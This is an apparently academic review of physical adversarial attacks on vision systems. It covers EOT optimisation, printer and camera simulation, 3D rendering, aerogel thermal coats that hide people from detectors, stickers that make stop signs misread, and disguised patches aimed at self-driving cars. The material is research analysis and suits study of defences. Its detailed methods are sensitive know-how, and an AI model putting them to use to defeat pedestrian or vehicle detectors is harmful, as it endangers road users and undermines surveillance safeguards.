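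JPEG compression, tested as a defence, removed most of full CAP's advantage. Compressing the photographs raised the success of CAP without the simulated ISP from 70.0% to 90.8%, and of CAP with random settings from 68.3% to 89.2%, while full CAP fell slightly, to 93.3%. Wei and colleagues reasonably conclude that compression is a poor defence, but the results also suggest that the benefit of simulating the ISP may depend on how a system stores its pictures.

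The digital tests also fit poorly with the researchers' view that ISPs naturally weaken attacks. All four ISP settings in their main comparison raised AdvPatch's success rate, from 19.7% to between 22.9% and 38.3%. They also raised the rate for a patch of random noise, so some of the increase probably came from the processing making people harder to detect. The physical cameras also differ in lens, sensor and exposure, which the simulated ISP doesn't cover.

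In the physical tests, the detector's results for people without patches stayed fairly stable across cameras. Raw sensor readings vary much more. *RAWild* (2026), which develops an object detector for raw images, reports that differences in bit depth, colour response and exposure prevent one detector from working well across sensors. Image signal processors (ISPs) seem to remove most of these differences for ordinary objects but not for adversarial patterns.

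Other attacks model the camera during optimisation. According to *ISPCloak* (2026), the projector-based attack ProjAttacker has a differentiable ISP model. *ISPCloak* itself uses a simulated ISP to help AI-generated images evade deepfake detectors. *CAAP* uses its random capture model to optimise a single patch that can work on many palms.

### Thermal cameras and lidar

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so an attacker needs a pattern of warm and cool areas instead of colours. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, made one by fixing 36 squares of aerogel, an insulating material, inside a coat. The squares, each 6 cm wide, keep body heat from reaching the coat's surface, so they appear dark in a thermal image, while the coat looks ordinary in visible light. The optimisation adjusts only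 the position and rotation of each square.

Recapture no longer involves colour filters or white balance, but the size of the pattern's squares still matters. In simulation, the attack's success rate against the YOLOv9 detector rose from 51.3% with 2 cm squares to 86.4% with 6 cm squares, then fell to 78.1% with 12 cm squares. The rise may be partly due to resolution, but the number of squares stayed the same, so the 6 cm squares also insulated nine times as much of the coat as the 2 cm squares. Covering more of the coat does not always help, since the same group had earlier found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect.

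The researchers then filmed volunteers turning on the spot 3, 5 or 7 m from a thermal camera.

| Clothing | Success indoors | Success outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Coat with randomly placed squares | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Coat with optimised squares | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The random control shows that most of the effect comes from the arrangement of the squares rather than the aerogel. In a separate test with volunteers facing the camera, success stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 m and dropped quickly beyond that because the pattern became too small in the image.

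Zhu and colleagues suggest that hot weather may partly explain the difference between indoor and outdoor results. Above about 30 °C, the squares are nearly as warm as the wearer's body, so the pattern loses contrast, much as a projected pattern does in sunlight. Success among standing volunteers also fell from 81.1% with their arms hanging to 60.8% with their arms crossed, because crossed arms cover part of the pattern.

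Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete pictures. Lin, Niu and colleagues optimised clothing textures on a computer and then made the clothes (*Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, 2025). In real-world tests, the clothes significantly degraded pedestrian detection from event data.

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and outputs a cloud of points. An attacker can change the shape of an object or interfere with the pulses. The attacks that Zhu and colleagues review include 3D-printed obstacles, a specially shaped object on the roof of a simulated car, and lasers aimed at the sensor. The spacing between points limits attacks that rely on shape. If neighbouring beams are 0.2° apart, the points on a surface facing the sensor are about 3.5 cm apart at 10 m and 10.5 cm apart at 30 m, so a small bump that returns several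 points at 10 m may return none at 30 m.

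## How is a perturbation made robust to distortions that cannot be known exactly?

An attacker who cannot predict exactly how an object will look on camera can still list plausible distances, angles and lighting conditions, and search for one pattern that works under most of them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a general method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Many later physical attacks build on it.

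### From one image to an average over many

An ordinary targeted attack looks for the perturbation d that minimises

L(x + d, y\*), subject to ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where y\* is the class the attacker wants. In a physical attack, the model receives C(P(x + d)) instead of x + d, and the attacker knows neither P nor C exactly. EOT replaces them with a random transformation t, drawn from a distribution T that the attacker chooses, and minimises the average loss:

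E[L(t(x + d), y\*)], subject to E[dist(t(x + d), t(x))] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over all t in T.

The limit on the perturbation also changes, because it now applies after the transformation. This matters most for a solid object, where x is a flat texture that wraps around the surface. A texture pixel may fill a large part of one view and be hidden in the next, so distance in the texture file is a poor measure of how much the object's appearance changes. Athalye and colleagues measured distance in LAB, a colour space in which pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. In practice they replaced the hard limit with a penalty and minimised the average of L + λ·dist, where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

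Nobody can average over every possible transformation, but the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step the attacker therefore draws n random transformations and uses

gradient ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(tᵢ(x + d), y\*).

The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so 40 independent samples leave about a sixth of the error of one. Drawing new samples at each step also lets the errors average out over the whole optimisation. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 for solid objects, but reused up to 32 views from the previous step because computing new ones was slow. Shrestha and colleagues, who optimised the aerial decals, used one view and one random simulation of printing at each of 3,000 steps.

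Each gradient must pass back through the transformation. Rotating, shifting, rescaling and brightening an image can all be written as t(x) = Ax + b, so the gradient for the original image is Aᵀ (the transpose of the matrix A) times the gradient at the model's input. If A blurs the image, Aᵀ blurs the gradient, so the attack adds little of the detail that the blur would remove. Some distortions, such as rounding, have no useful gradient and need a workaround such as the straight-through estimator.

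### Why averaging favours coarse patterns

For example, an attacker might want to raise a model's loss on a four-pixel image by changing each pixel by up to 2. The image is equally likely to reach the model in place or shifted one pixel to the right, with the last pixel moving to the front.

Suppose the gradient at the model's input is (+1, −1, +1, −1). When the image shifts right, each pixel lands in its neighbour's place, so the gradient for the original pixels becomes (−1, +1, −1, +1). The shifted and unshifted gradients cancel at every pixel, so no change to the pixels helps on average. A coarser gradient, (+1, +1, −1, −1), becomes (+1, −1, −1, +1) after the shift, and the average of the two is (+1, 0, −1, 0). Its absolute values add up to 2, half the original total of 4.

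The table shows how much each perturbation raises the loss, treating the loss as linear.

| Gradient | Perturbation | In place | Shifted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Ordinary: (+2, −2, +2, −2) | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| Coarse | Ordinary: (+2, +2, −2, −2) | +8 | 0 | +4 |
| Coarse | From the averaged gradient: (+2, 0, −2, 0) | +4 | +4 | +4 |

A one-pixel shift makes the ordinary fine perturbation counterproductive. A two-pixel shift would do the same to the ordinary coarse one, so how coarse a pattern must be depends on which distortions the attacker includes. Shifts weaken a perturbation less against a real network, because the network's gradient partly follows an object as it moves.

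Both coarse perturbations raise the loss by 4 on average. But if the model makes a mistake whenever the loss rises by at least 3, the ordinary one works in only one position and the other works in both. The average alone doesn't show this difference, a weakness that a 2026 attack is designed to correct.

### A turtle and a baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation, against Inception v3. They assigned a random target class to each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and optimised each perturbation over rotations of up to 22.5°, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and small changes of brightness. Over 1,000 new random transformations of each perturbed picture, the model chose the target class 96.4% of the time on average. It chose the correct class 0.9% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the original pictures.

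For solid objects, the transformation was a computer rendering from a random viewpoint. With the viewpoint and lighting fixed, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the rendering again has the form Ax + b, with a new A and b for every view. The tests covered ten objects, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target classes each. Average success was 83.4%, with a standard deviation between examples of 21.7 points, compared with 4.4 for flat pictures.

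Sampling from the true distribution of photographs of a printed object would require a perfect model of all the physics involved. Athalye and colleagues therefore used a rough approximation with wide ranges. They multiplied brightness by 0.5 to 2, scaled each colour channel separately by 0.7 to 1.3, and added camera noise. The separate colour scaling represented the variation in colour between prints from their 3D printer.

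Researchers printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, then took 100 photographs of each from many sides.

| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier correctly recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it mislabelled an altered print as something other than the target, the label was often similar to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. These results show that such adversarial objects can exist, but two objects are too few to reliably estimate how often a printed attack would succeed.

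A proxy can cover a distortion without describing it accurately. If a printer makes red 20% weaker, the range of 0.7 to 1.3 includes that error even if nobody has measured it. EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen ranges. The camera distance in this experiment varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 in the renderer's units, so the optimisation never tested the pattern at twice that distance, for example.

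Athalye and colleagues name two cases in which EOT fails. The limit on the perturbation may be too tight for any pattern to work, or the distribution of transformations may be too broad for any pattern to work across it. Their extreme example of a broad distribution is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. In less extreme cases, a broader distribution generally requires a larger perturbation.

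### Adding real photographs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, worried that synthetic transformations would miss subtle physical effects. Theirs were the altered stop signs that Lu and colleagues ran through two detectors. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), optimises over real photographs of the object from different distances and angles and in different light, along with synthetic crops, brightness changes and spatial distortions. It minimises

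λ‖M·d‖ₚ + NPS + E[L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d), y\*)],

where the average runs over the images xᵢ. M is a mask that confines the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign, and NPS is the non-printability score. Tᵢ moves and rotates the perturbation to match the sign's position in each image.

The photographs capture real lighting and camera noise, but only for a clean sign. Software adds the perturbation afterwards, so the camera never records it during the optimisation. The non-printability score and the synthetic changes therefore have to account for how printing and recapture will alter the perturbation.

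To place the mask, the researchers first optimised the perturbation over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change in a few places. They then put the mask over those places and optimised again with an L2 penalty.

"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tested black and white stickers on a real stop sign against two sign classifiers built for the study. A camera photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60° to one side. The classifier trained on American signs read the stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards it. The classifier trained mostly on German signs read it as "Speed Limit 80" at 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the frames from the car.

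Stickers shaped like graffiti worked against the first classifier at 10 of the 15 positions. All five failures were at 10 feet or closer, so being too far away did not cause them.

The researchers had cropped every picture by hand to match those used in the optimisation. When they later cropped less carefully, leaving most of the sign in view, the first classifier gave the chosen class 70% of the time on average and the second 60%. The classifiers still gave a wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases respectively. Careful cropping therefore mattered more for getting the chosen class than for causing an error.

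Athalye and colleagues object that taking and preparing many photographs for each attack is expensive and sometimes infeasible. They also see no clear way to extend the method to solid objects, where texture pixels map less simply to image pixels. Eykholt and colleagues reply that they altered real, full-sized objects, while the turtle and baseball were small replicas.

### Learning what the printer and camera do

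Jan and colleagues wanted to account for the distortions of real devices without photographing each new target. They printed 200 ImageNet pictures on a Canon inkjet printer, photographed the prints with an iPhone 6s, and trained a conditional generative adversarial network to turn an image file into an imitation of its photograph. In this network, a generator produces the imitations, a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs, and the generator learns to make them harder to tell apart.

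The two designs tested were pix2pix and CycleGAN. Pix2pix also compares each imitation with the matching photograph pixel by pixel, so the two must line up. CycleGAN does not need matched pairs, so it tolerates misalignment. For pix2pix, 200 training pictures seemed to be enough. The structural similarity of its imitations to the real photographs, where 1 means identical, was 0.37 after training on 50 pictures, 0.45 after 200 and 0.46 after 300.

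The attack passes the clean picture through this network once, then runs EOT on the imitation photograph, adds the perturbation to it, and prints the result. The perturbation never goes through the network. Jan and colleagues reasoned that a picture which has already lost what printing removes will lose less the next time. To check, they printed and photographed 30 pictures four times in succession and compared each result with the original.

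| Times printed and photographed | Structural similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1,789 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3,181 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 4,625 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 4,853 |

Similarity supports their reasoning, since it falls by 0.31 in the first round and by only 0.05 and 0.07 in the last two. Mean squared error supports it less well, because it grows by 1,800 in the first round and about 1,400 in each of the next two, and does not slow much until the fourth.

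The main test used 102 other pictures, and each attack targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Every attack produced its target class on all the digital files. The table shows how Inception v3 classified the photographs of the printouts. ε was 30 unless the table gives another value.

| Attack | Target class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97% |
| Basic iterative | 0% | 69% |
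| Basic iterative, ε = 70 | 1% | 45% |
| Robust Physical Perturbations | 55% | 17% |
| EOT | 78% | 3% |
| EOT on a real photograph of the printout | 84% | 2% |
| EOT on a CycleGAN imitation | 85% | 0% |
| EOT on a pix2pix imitation | 91% | 0% |

Averaging over transformations produced most of the improvement, raising success from 0% to 78% at the same ε. The pix2pix network added 13 percentage points. More than doubling the size of the basic perturbation raised success by only one percentage point, so size alone did not make it robust.

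Realism does not seem to explain the extra 13 points, because starting from a real photograph worked slightly worse than using either network, and CycleGAN did worse than pix2pix even though its imitations looked more like real photographs. Jan and colleagues suggest that the pix2pix imitations are easier to attack because they lose some of the original picture's features. With 102 pictures, the differences of six or seven points could also be due to chance. The comparison did not include printed imitations without a perturbation, so it is unclear how much the imitations weaken recognition by themselves.

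The score for Robust Physical Perturbations is surprising, because optimising on real photographs should have helped. The test may not have suited the method, which Eykholt and colleagues designed for stickers on an existing object. Jan and colleagues printed whole pictures, and they added the perturbation to the clean image file although the method had optimised it partly on photographs. Their result is therefore weak evidence against using photographs to optimise perturbations for signs.

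Next, they changed one part of the setup at a time without computing new perturbations. The table shows how often the model chose the target class.

| What changed | EOT with pix2pix | EOT alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% | 78% |
| Phone: Motorola Moto G5 Plus | 90% | 68% |
| Printer: Xerox laser | 97% | 91% |
| Model: Xception | 54% | 45% |
| Model: ResNet | 35% | 17% |
| Model: MobileNet | 37% | 21% |

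A new phone barely affected the pix2pix version, and a better printer helped both attacks. Jan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the Xerox's higher resolution, 1,600 dots per inch against the Canon's 600. With the better printer, the advantage of using the network shrank from 13 points to 6, as expected if there is less distortion to prepare for. Changing the model hurt the attacks far more than changing the phone or printer.

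The pix2pix version also worked better when the printout was turned. At 45°, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 33% for EOT alone, even though the network was trained only on straight-on photographs.

### When printing restores what the attack removed

*Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* (Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which printing works against the attacker. The target model identifies which printer produced a scanned page, for example to detect forged documents. The attacker scans a page, alters the scan to hide the printer's traces, and prints it again on the same printer, which adds fresh traces. Ordinary EOT does not prepare the perturbation for these traces, because random rotations and brightness changes do not imitate them.

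The researchers trained a pix2pix network and a CycleGAN on small patches from 100 printed and scanned pictures of faces. The pix2pix training used 4,678 patches that software had aligned with the original files. Unlike Jan and colleagues, they put the networks inside EOT as two more transformations, each with a 50% chance of being used. The perturbation therefore passed through the simulated printer and scanner, and the gradient passed back through them.

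The test used 20 documents. The model labels the ten patches with the most signal energy and assigns the document to the printer with the most votes. The table gives the results of the iterative attack after reprinting and scanning.

| Attack | ε (on a scale from 0 to 1) | Success on all patches | Success on the ten voting patches | Documents misattributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.03 | 27.2% | 15.5% | 10% |
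| EOT | 0.15 | 75.3% | 33.5% | 25% |
| EOT with simulators | 0.40 | 85.8% | 69.0% | 70% |

A second attack, the optimisation method of Carlini and Wagner, gave a similar pattern, with 10%, 20% and 65% of documents misattributed.

The attacks are hard to compare because, as the ε column shows, the one with simulators was allowed a much larger perturbation than EOT alone, and it used that allowance. Based on the reported signal-to-noise ratios, its typical change per pixel was about 56 out of 255, compared with 25 for EOT alone and 4 for the basic attack. Purnekar and colleagues did not report EOT alone at ε = 0.40, so their results don't show how much of the rise from 25% to 70% came from the simulators and how much from the stronger perturbation. Their conclusion that EOT was not enough without the simulators is still plausible, given their account of the reprinted traces.

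They repeated the comparison on a licence-plate detector, altering only the plate in a picture of a car, then printing the picture and photographing it with a phone. EOT alone hid 11 of 19 plates, and EOT with the CycleGAN hid 14, but the second attack again had more steps and a limit three times as large. Here even EOT alone worked on most plates, because a plate detector relies on bold characters and borders instead of the faint marks of a particular printer.

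### Rendering the object

A flat print can be modeled with only simple geometric transformations, but a pattern that covers a car curves around it, reflects light and is hidden on the far side. A renderer can compute these effects from a 3D mesh, a texture, a camera position and a description of the light. To use the renderer inside EOT, an attacker also needs the gradient of the rendered image with respect to the texture.

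Athalye and colleagues got this gradient from the linear formula Ax + b. More general renderers usually assign each pixel to a single surface, so the image changes abruptly where the assignment changes, leaving no usable gradient there. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a renderer that makes these changes gradual. A pixel near an edge takes part of its colour from each side, overlapping surfaces blend according to probabilities, and the renderer interpolates between neighbouring texture pixels. It also models how the surface reflects direct light and light from its surroundings.

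Varying the viewpoint and lighting realistically takes more preparation than listing random rotations. Liu and colleagues took their scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, and recorded the lighting and the car's position relative to the camera for every picture. *PhyCamo*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, describes a choice between simple changes such as flips and shifts, which are easy but rough, and 3D scenes, which are more realistic but take a lot of manual work. Its compromise is to shrink a picture and use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill in new surroundings, as though the camera had moved back. A separate step varies the brightness.

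*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from photographs of the real object instead of a ready-made mesh. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the object as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until renderings match the photographs. In the standard version, each blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction, which mixes the lighting into the surface colour. An optimiser can then give one spot different colours from different sides, which no real sticker can do. *R-PGA* therefore stores the surface's own colour separately from the light and optimises only that colour. When the lighting changes, a network adjusts the background to match.

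### Averages and worst cases

Lou and colleagues also object to EOT's use of an average. They mapped where three earlier attacks on cars failed and found that all three failed from similar directions. As in the four-pixel example, an attack can have a good average and still fail reliably under some conditions.

One method keeps a difficulty score sᵢ for each combination of angle, distance and lighting. Whenever a combination comes up, the method updates its score with the latest loss, which is the detector's confidence in the car, so a high score means that the attack is failing. It samples combination i with a probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ), where τ controls how strongly the sampling favours hard cases. With τ = 1, a combination whose score is 2 points higher comes up about seven times as often.

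This sampling steers the optimisation towards minimising

τ log Σ exp(Lᵢ/τ),

a smooth quantity that is never lower than the largest single loss Lᵢ. Lou and colleagues present the two as mathematically equivalent. That holds exactly only when each score equals the current loss, whereas theirs is a running average that lags behind as the pattern changes.

The choice of loss may cause part of the problem that this sampling solves. When a detector is very confident, a small change to the pattern hardly alters its confidence, so a loss based directly on confidence has a weak gradient on the hardest views. Shrestha and colleagues noticed the same property in the loss for their decals, but tested it and found that it was not what limited their attack.

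In simulation, Lou and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is lower when a detector misses more cars or raises more false alarms. Across six detectors, the score was 0.068 for the full method, 0.097 without the hard-case sampling, 0.107 without the matched background and 0.126 without separate lighting. The matched background and separate lighting, which made the scenes more realistic, therefore helped at least as much as the sampling.

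The physical test used printed stickers on a 1:24 scale model car, with about 1,200 photographs for each method, taken in three levels of light. The table shows the average precision of YOLOv3, the detector on which the paper's own pattern was optimised.

| Pattern | Normal light | Low light | Average of three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| DTA (2022) | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.833 |
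| ACTIVE (2023) | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
| GCAC (2025) | 0.235 | 0.815 | 0.562 |
| RAUCA-E2E (2025) | 0.221 | 0.453 | 0.345 |
| R-PGA | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.284 |

GCAC worked well in normal light and hardly at all in low light, so testing under one kind of lighting can miss a serious weakness. By Lou and colleagues' own figures, the improvement over ACTIVE, the best earlier attack, was 0.044. They call RAUCA-E2E their closest competitor and report an improvement of 0.061 over it. ACTIVE also held up nearly as well in low light, so separating colour from lighting may not be the only way to cope with dim scenes.

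### What each approach costs and assumes

| Approach | What the attacker needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| EOT with chosen ranges (Athalye and colleagues) | A list of transformations and their ranges | The real distortions fall within the ranges |
| Photographs plus synthetic changes (Eykholt and colleagues) | Many photographs of each new object | The photographs cover the conditions of the attack |
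| Colour map (*TRAP*) | One photographed board of colours | A colour shifts in the same way wherever it appears |
| Imitation photograph as the starting picture (Jan and colleagues) | 200 printed and photographed pictures, once | The attacker can print the whole picture |
| Simulated printer and scanner inside EOT (Purnekar and colleagues) | 100 printed and scanned pictures, and hundreds of passes through the training data | The real devices behave like the simulated ones |
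| Rendering from a mesh (Liu and colleagues) | A 3D model, with the position and lighting for every scene | Simulated scenes resemble real ones |
| Rendering from photographs (Lou and colleagues) | Photographs from many sides, 20,000 optimisation steps and four graphics cards | The reconstruction separates colour from light correctly |

Optimising on the real equipment, as some projector attacks do, avoids most of these assumptions but ties the result to one setup.

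Jan and colleagues' network takes more work to set up than a colour map, but once trained it works for any picture. An attacker who photographs the target instead has to start again with every new object.

Liu and colleagues describe differentiable rendering with EOT as "relatively mature solutions" to physical distortion, and regard transfer to unknown models as the harder problem. Tests on other networks by Jan and colleagues support this view, as do the results in *R-PGA*. Its pattern, optimised on YOLOv3, lowered the average precision of DINO, a newer detector, only from 0.899 to 0.742 in simulation.

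But distortion still makes attacks much less effective. The *R-PGA* pattern left YOLOv3 with about 4% of its original average precision in simulation, but 31% on the model car. The two tests used different cars, backgrounds and distances, so the difference does not measure the renderer's error alone. Shrestha and colleagues simulated random variation in ink, paper, gloss and light at every step, yet they detected no effect in a small printed test.

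## Why do physical attacks usually drop the small-norm limit?

Most attacks that survive printing and recapture are easy to see, such as stickers on a sign, a patterned patch or a texture covering a whole car. Attackers gave up small norm bounds for three reasons. Distortion weakens a perturbation, so it has to start larger. The bound limits the difference between two digital files, but a passer-by sees the object and the model receives a photograph of it. Someone who alters an object cannot alter the rest of the scene, so the attack has to fit into part of the image.

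### Distortion raises the size an attack needs

A linear model shows how quickly the required size grows. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the model's score is a weighted sum of those values. Each weight is randomly +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker has to raise the score by 1.

In the digital file, the attacker changes each pixel's value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε, so an ε of 0.01, or about 2.6 on the 0-to-255 scale, is enough.

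If the camera now replaces each block of 4 by 4 pixels with its average, the changes in the original pattern mostly cancel within each block, and the pattern raises the score by only about 0.06, a sixteenth of what the attacker needs. The best pattern for this camera moves all 16 pixels of a block together, in the direction of the sum of their weights. The sum of 16 random signs has an average absolute value of 3.14, so a typical block contributes 0.0314ε and all 625 blocks contribute about 19.6ε. The attacker therefore needs an ε of about 0.051, or 13 out of 255. If printing also halves the contrast, ε has to double to about 0.10, or 26 out of 255. This is ten times the ε needed for the digital attack and well above the maximum of 16 that Kurakin and colleagues set.

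The example probably overstates how much of the perturbation averaging removes. A real network's weights on neighbouring pixels partly agree, and if all 16 in a block agreed, averaging would remove nothing. Some faint perturbations survive a printer and a camera, but an attacker generally has to use a stronger pattern, a coarser one or both to compensate for what the distortion removes.

Perturbations also tend to need to be larger when they must survive a wider range of distortions. Athalye and colleagues note that an image that must withstand only rotations of up to 30° needs a smaller change than one that must also withstand shifts and rescaling. Their average distance per pixel was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for flat pictures and 5.9 × 10⁻³ for solid objects seen from any side, about a hundred times as large. This was not a controlled comparison, because the objects differed from the pictures and the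 researchers chose the penalty on distance differently. They also predicted that a more faithful 3D printer, or a better model of the printer's gamut, would have let them use smaller perturbations.

A physical perturbation must also be strong enough for the sensor to record it, as Wei, Tang and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey.

### The bound compares the wrong images

The norm ‖d‖ₚ measures the difference between the files x and x + d before printing, but printing can change an image by much more than that. In Jan and colleagues' test, printing and photographing an unaltered picture once typically changed its values by about 42 out of 255, far more than a perturbation with an ε of 16 would.

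Comparing a photograph of the altered object with the original file would mostly measure distortion from the printer and camera. Athalye and colleagues avoided this by measuring distance after the transformation, between renderings of the original and altered object from the same viewpoint and in the same light.

They measured this distance in LAB, whose three coordinates are lightness, a scale from green to red and a scale from blue to yellow. If a mid-grey pixel has red, green and blue values of 128, raising all three by 16 gives a slightly lighter grey, about 6 units away in LAB. Raising green by 16 and lowering the other two by 16 gives a distinct green tint, more than 22 units away. Both changes have the same L-infinity and L2 size, so neither norm reflects this difference.

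LAB distance still compares colours one position at a time, whereas people judge whole objects. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It is not necessary because a slight shift or rotation barely changes how a picture looks but changes nearly every number in it. In two 32-by-32-pixel examples, this changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers, and at least one of them by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

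Sharif, Bauer and Reiter recruited 399 people for online studies to show that a small norm does not guarantee that an altered image looks like the original. Separate groups labelled original images, ordinary adversarial images, and images altered to mislead both people and the network while keeping the norm small. Changing about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits was enough to reduce people's accuracy to 3%. They stress that this shows what a bound permits, and that earlier adversarial examples may still have been imperceptible. The images were also tiny, so a few pixels could change the shape of a digit. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) similarly argues that removing a few important edges from a larger picture can change what a person sees without producing a large norm.

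For physical objects, the more important problem with the small-norm limit is that a change doesn't need a small norm to avoid suspicion. If a person wearing an altered shirt turns slightly, almost every pixel of the shirt in the image changes, but nobody becomes more suspicious.

Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore redefine the limit for physical attacks. They apply it to the example that reaches the model after the attack has been manufactured and recaptured by a camera, and they replace the pixel norm with a measure of how natural the example looks to people. Their standard, "perceptible but not conspicuous", describes the aim better than an ε does, but they don't specify how to calculate the measure. The limit also still applies to the camera's image, although a bystander looks at the object directly.

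The camera's view and a bystander's view can differ greatly. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) attacks face recognition that uses near-infrared light. Its alterations show up in the infrared image, but people cannot see them in visible light. As the wearer changed pose, the attack succeeded in 71% to 95% of video frames, depending on the model. A distance computed from the infrared image would not measure what a bystander notices.

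### Changing a few pixels freely

Changing every pixel slightly requires control of the whole image. *DPatch* (2018), an early attack on object detectors, notes that such control is rarely feasible against webcams and self-driving cars. For example, an attacker wearing glasses can alter the glasses but not the wall in the background.

Sharif and colleagues turned to eyeglass frames partly because they thought it was probably impossible to change a real face in exactly the way their digital perturbations required. The frames covered only about 6.5% of the face image, or roughly 3,300 of its 50,176 pixels, but their colours could change without a norm bound. The altered image is

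x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where m is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere, p is the pattern, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. This resembles an L0 bound, except that the attacker also fixes which pixels may change.

Using the smaller area reduced success surprisingly little in digital tests. Altered frames let attackers evade recognition in every attempt against three networks. They also let attackers impersonate a chosen person every time on two of the networks, and 91.67% of the time on the third, which could recognise 2,622 people.

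Large changes to a small area can fool real networks because these networks respond strongly to particular shapes and colours, which an attacker who can set pixels freely can draw. The linear example does not capture this, because it only adds up pixels with random weights. In that example, an attacker limited to 6.5% of the pixels needs an ε of 0.15 (39 out of 255) on the file, and about 0.78 (200 out of 255) once the camera averages blocks. If printing also halves the contrast, the required change is 1.57, which is more than the full range from black to white, so the attack is impossible.

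*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), a follow-up by the eyeglass researchers, tested how much the colours in such a region must be allowed to change. With each value limited to a change of 0.12 (31 out of 255) from a solid starting colour, the frames evaded four networks in 37% to 85% of digital attempts and impersonated a chosen person in at most 13%. The lowest limit that roughly matched the unlimited attack was 0.47 (120 out of 255). These tests involved no printing, so distortion cannot explain the need for large changes. But the attack limited to 0.12 ran for 100 steps instead of 300, which may account for some of its failures.

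Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, went further by making a pattern that does not depend on the picture around it. They maximised

E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))],

where ŷ is the chosen class and A places patch p on picture x at location l after a random rotation and rescaling t. The average covers pictures and locations as well as transformations, so the same patch has to work in any scene. There is no penalty for differing from the original, because the patch replaces what was there.

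In one demonstration, the VGG16 classifier labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. For each patch size, they also pasted patches at random positions in 400 pictures, using a photograph of a real toaster as a control. The optimised patches were far more effective than the photograph, so adding a picture of the target class does not explain the result.

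Brown and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to name the most salient object in a picture, because each training picture has a single label even when it shows several objects. On this view, the patch works because it is more salient than any real object. This explains an attack that makes a classifier report a toaster, but it does not obviously explain patches that make a detector miss the person carrying them.

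A patch still has to be large enough to dominate the scene. A printed patch transferred to a commercial recognition app only when it filled a significant part of the image, although the researchers had not optimised its colours for printing. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports that, in digital tests on the ResNet classifier, attack success rose with patch size and approached 100% at 64 by 64 pixels.

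Brown and colleagues also question whether attackers need to hide their changes. Many systems run without a person checking each input, and people who do notice a patch may take it for art. Attackers also have a reason to prefer large changes if designers have trained the model to resist small ones.

### From invisible to plausible

An attacker who expects to be seen needs a pattern that doesn't arouse suspicion. Sharif and colleagues called an attack inconspicuous if people either cannot perceive it or find it natural. They chose glasses partly because people commonly wear them, so a wearer can plausibly deny any intent. The total variation penalty also helped make the attack inconspicuous, because it favours smooth areas of colour, which look more like an ordinary design.

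One way to make a pattern plausible is to choose a harmless picture and keep the patch close to it. Brown and colleagues did this with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign, and the disguised patch kept much of its power. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), in which pedestrians carry patches to fool self-driving cars, adds a disguise term to the attack loss:

total loss = L + k · ‖patch − disguise‖₂.

This attack uses the pixel norm again, but to measure distance from a picture of a flower instead of from the unaltered scene. A larger k keeps the flower more recognisable but weakens the attack. The researchers chose a red camellia because its colour and structure resemble a stop sign, which made the attack stronger and more reliable. That choice is hard to reconcile with their requirement that a disguise should not resemble the target class.

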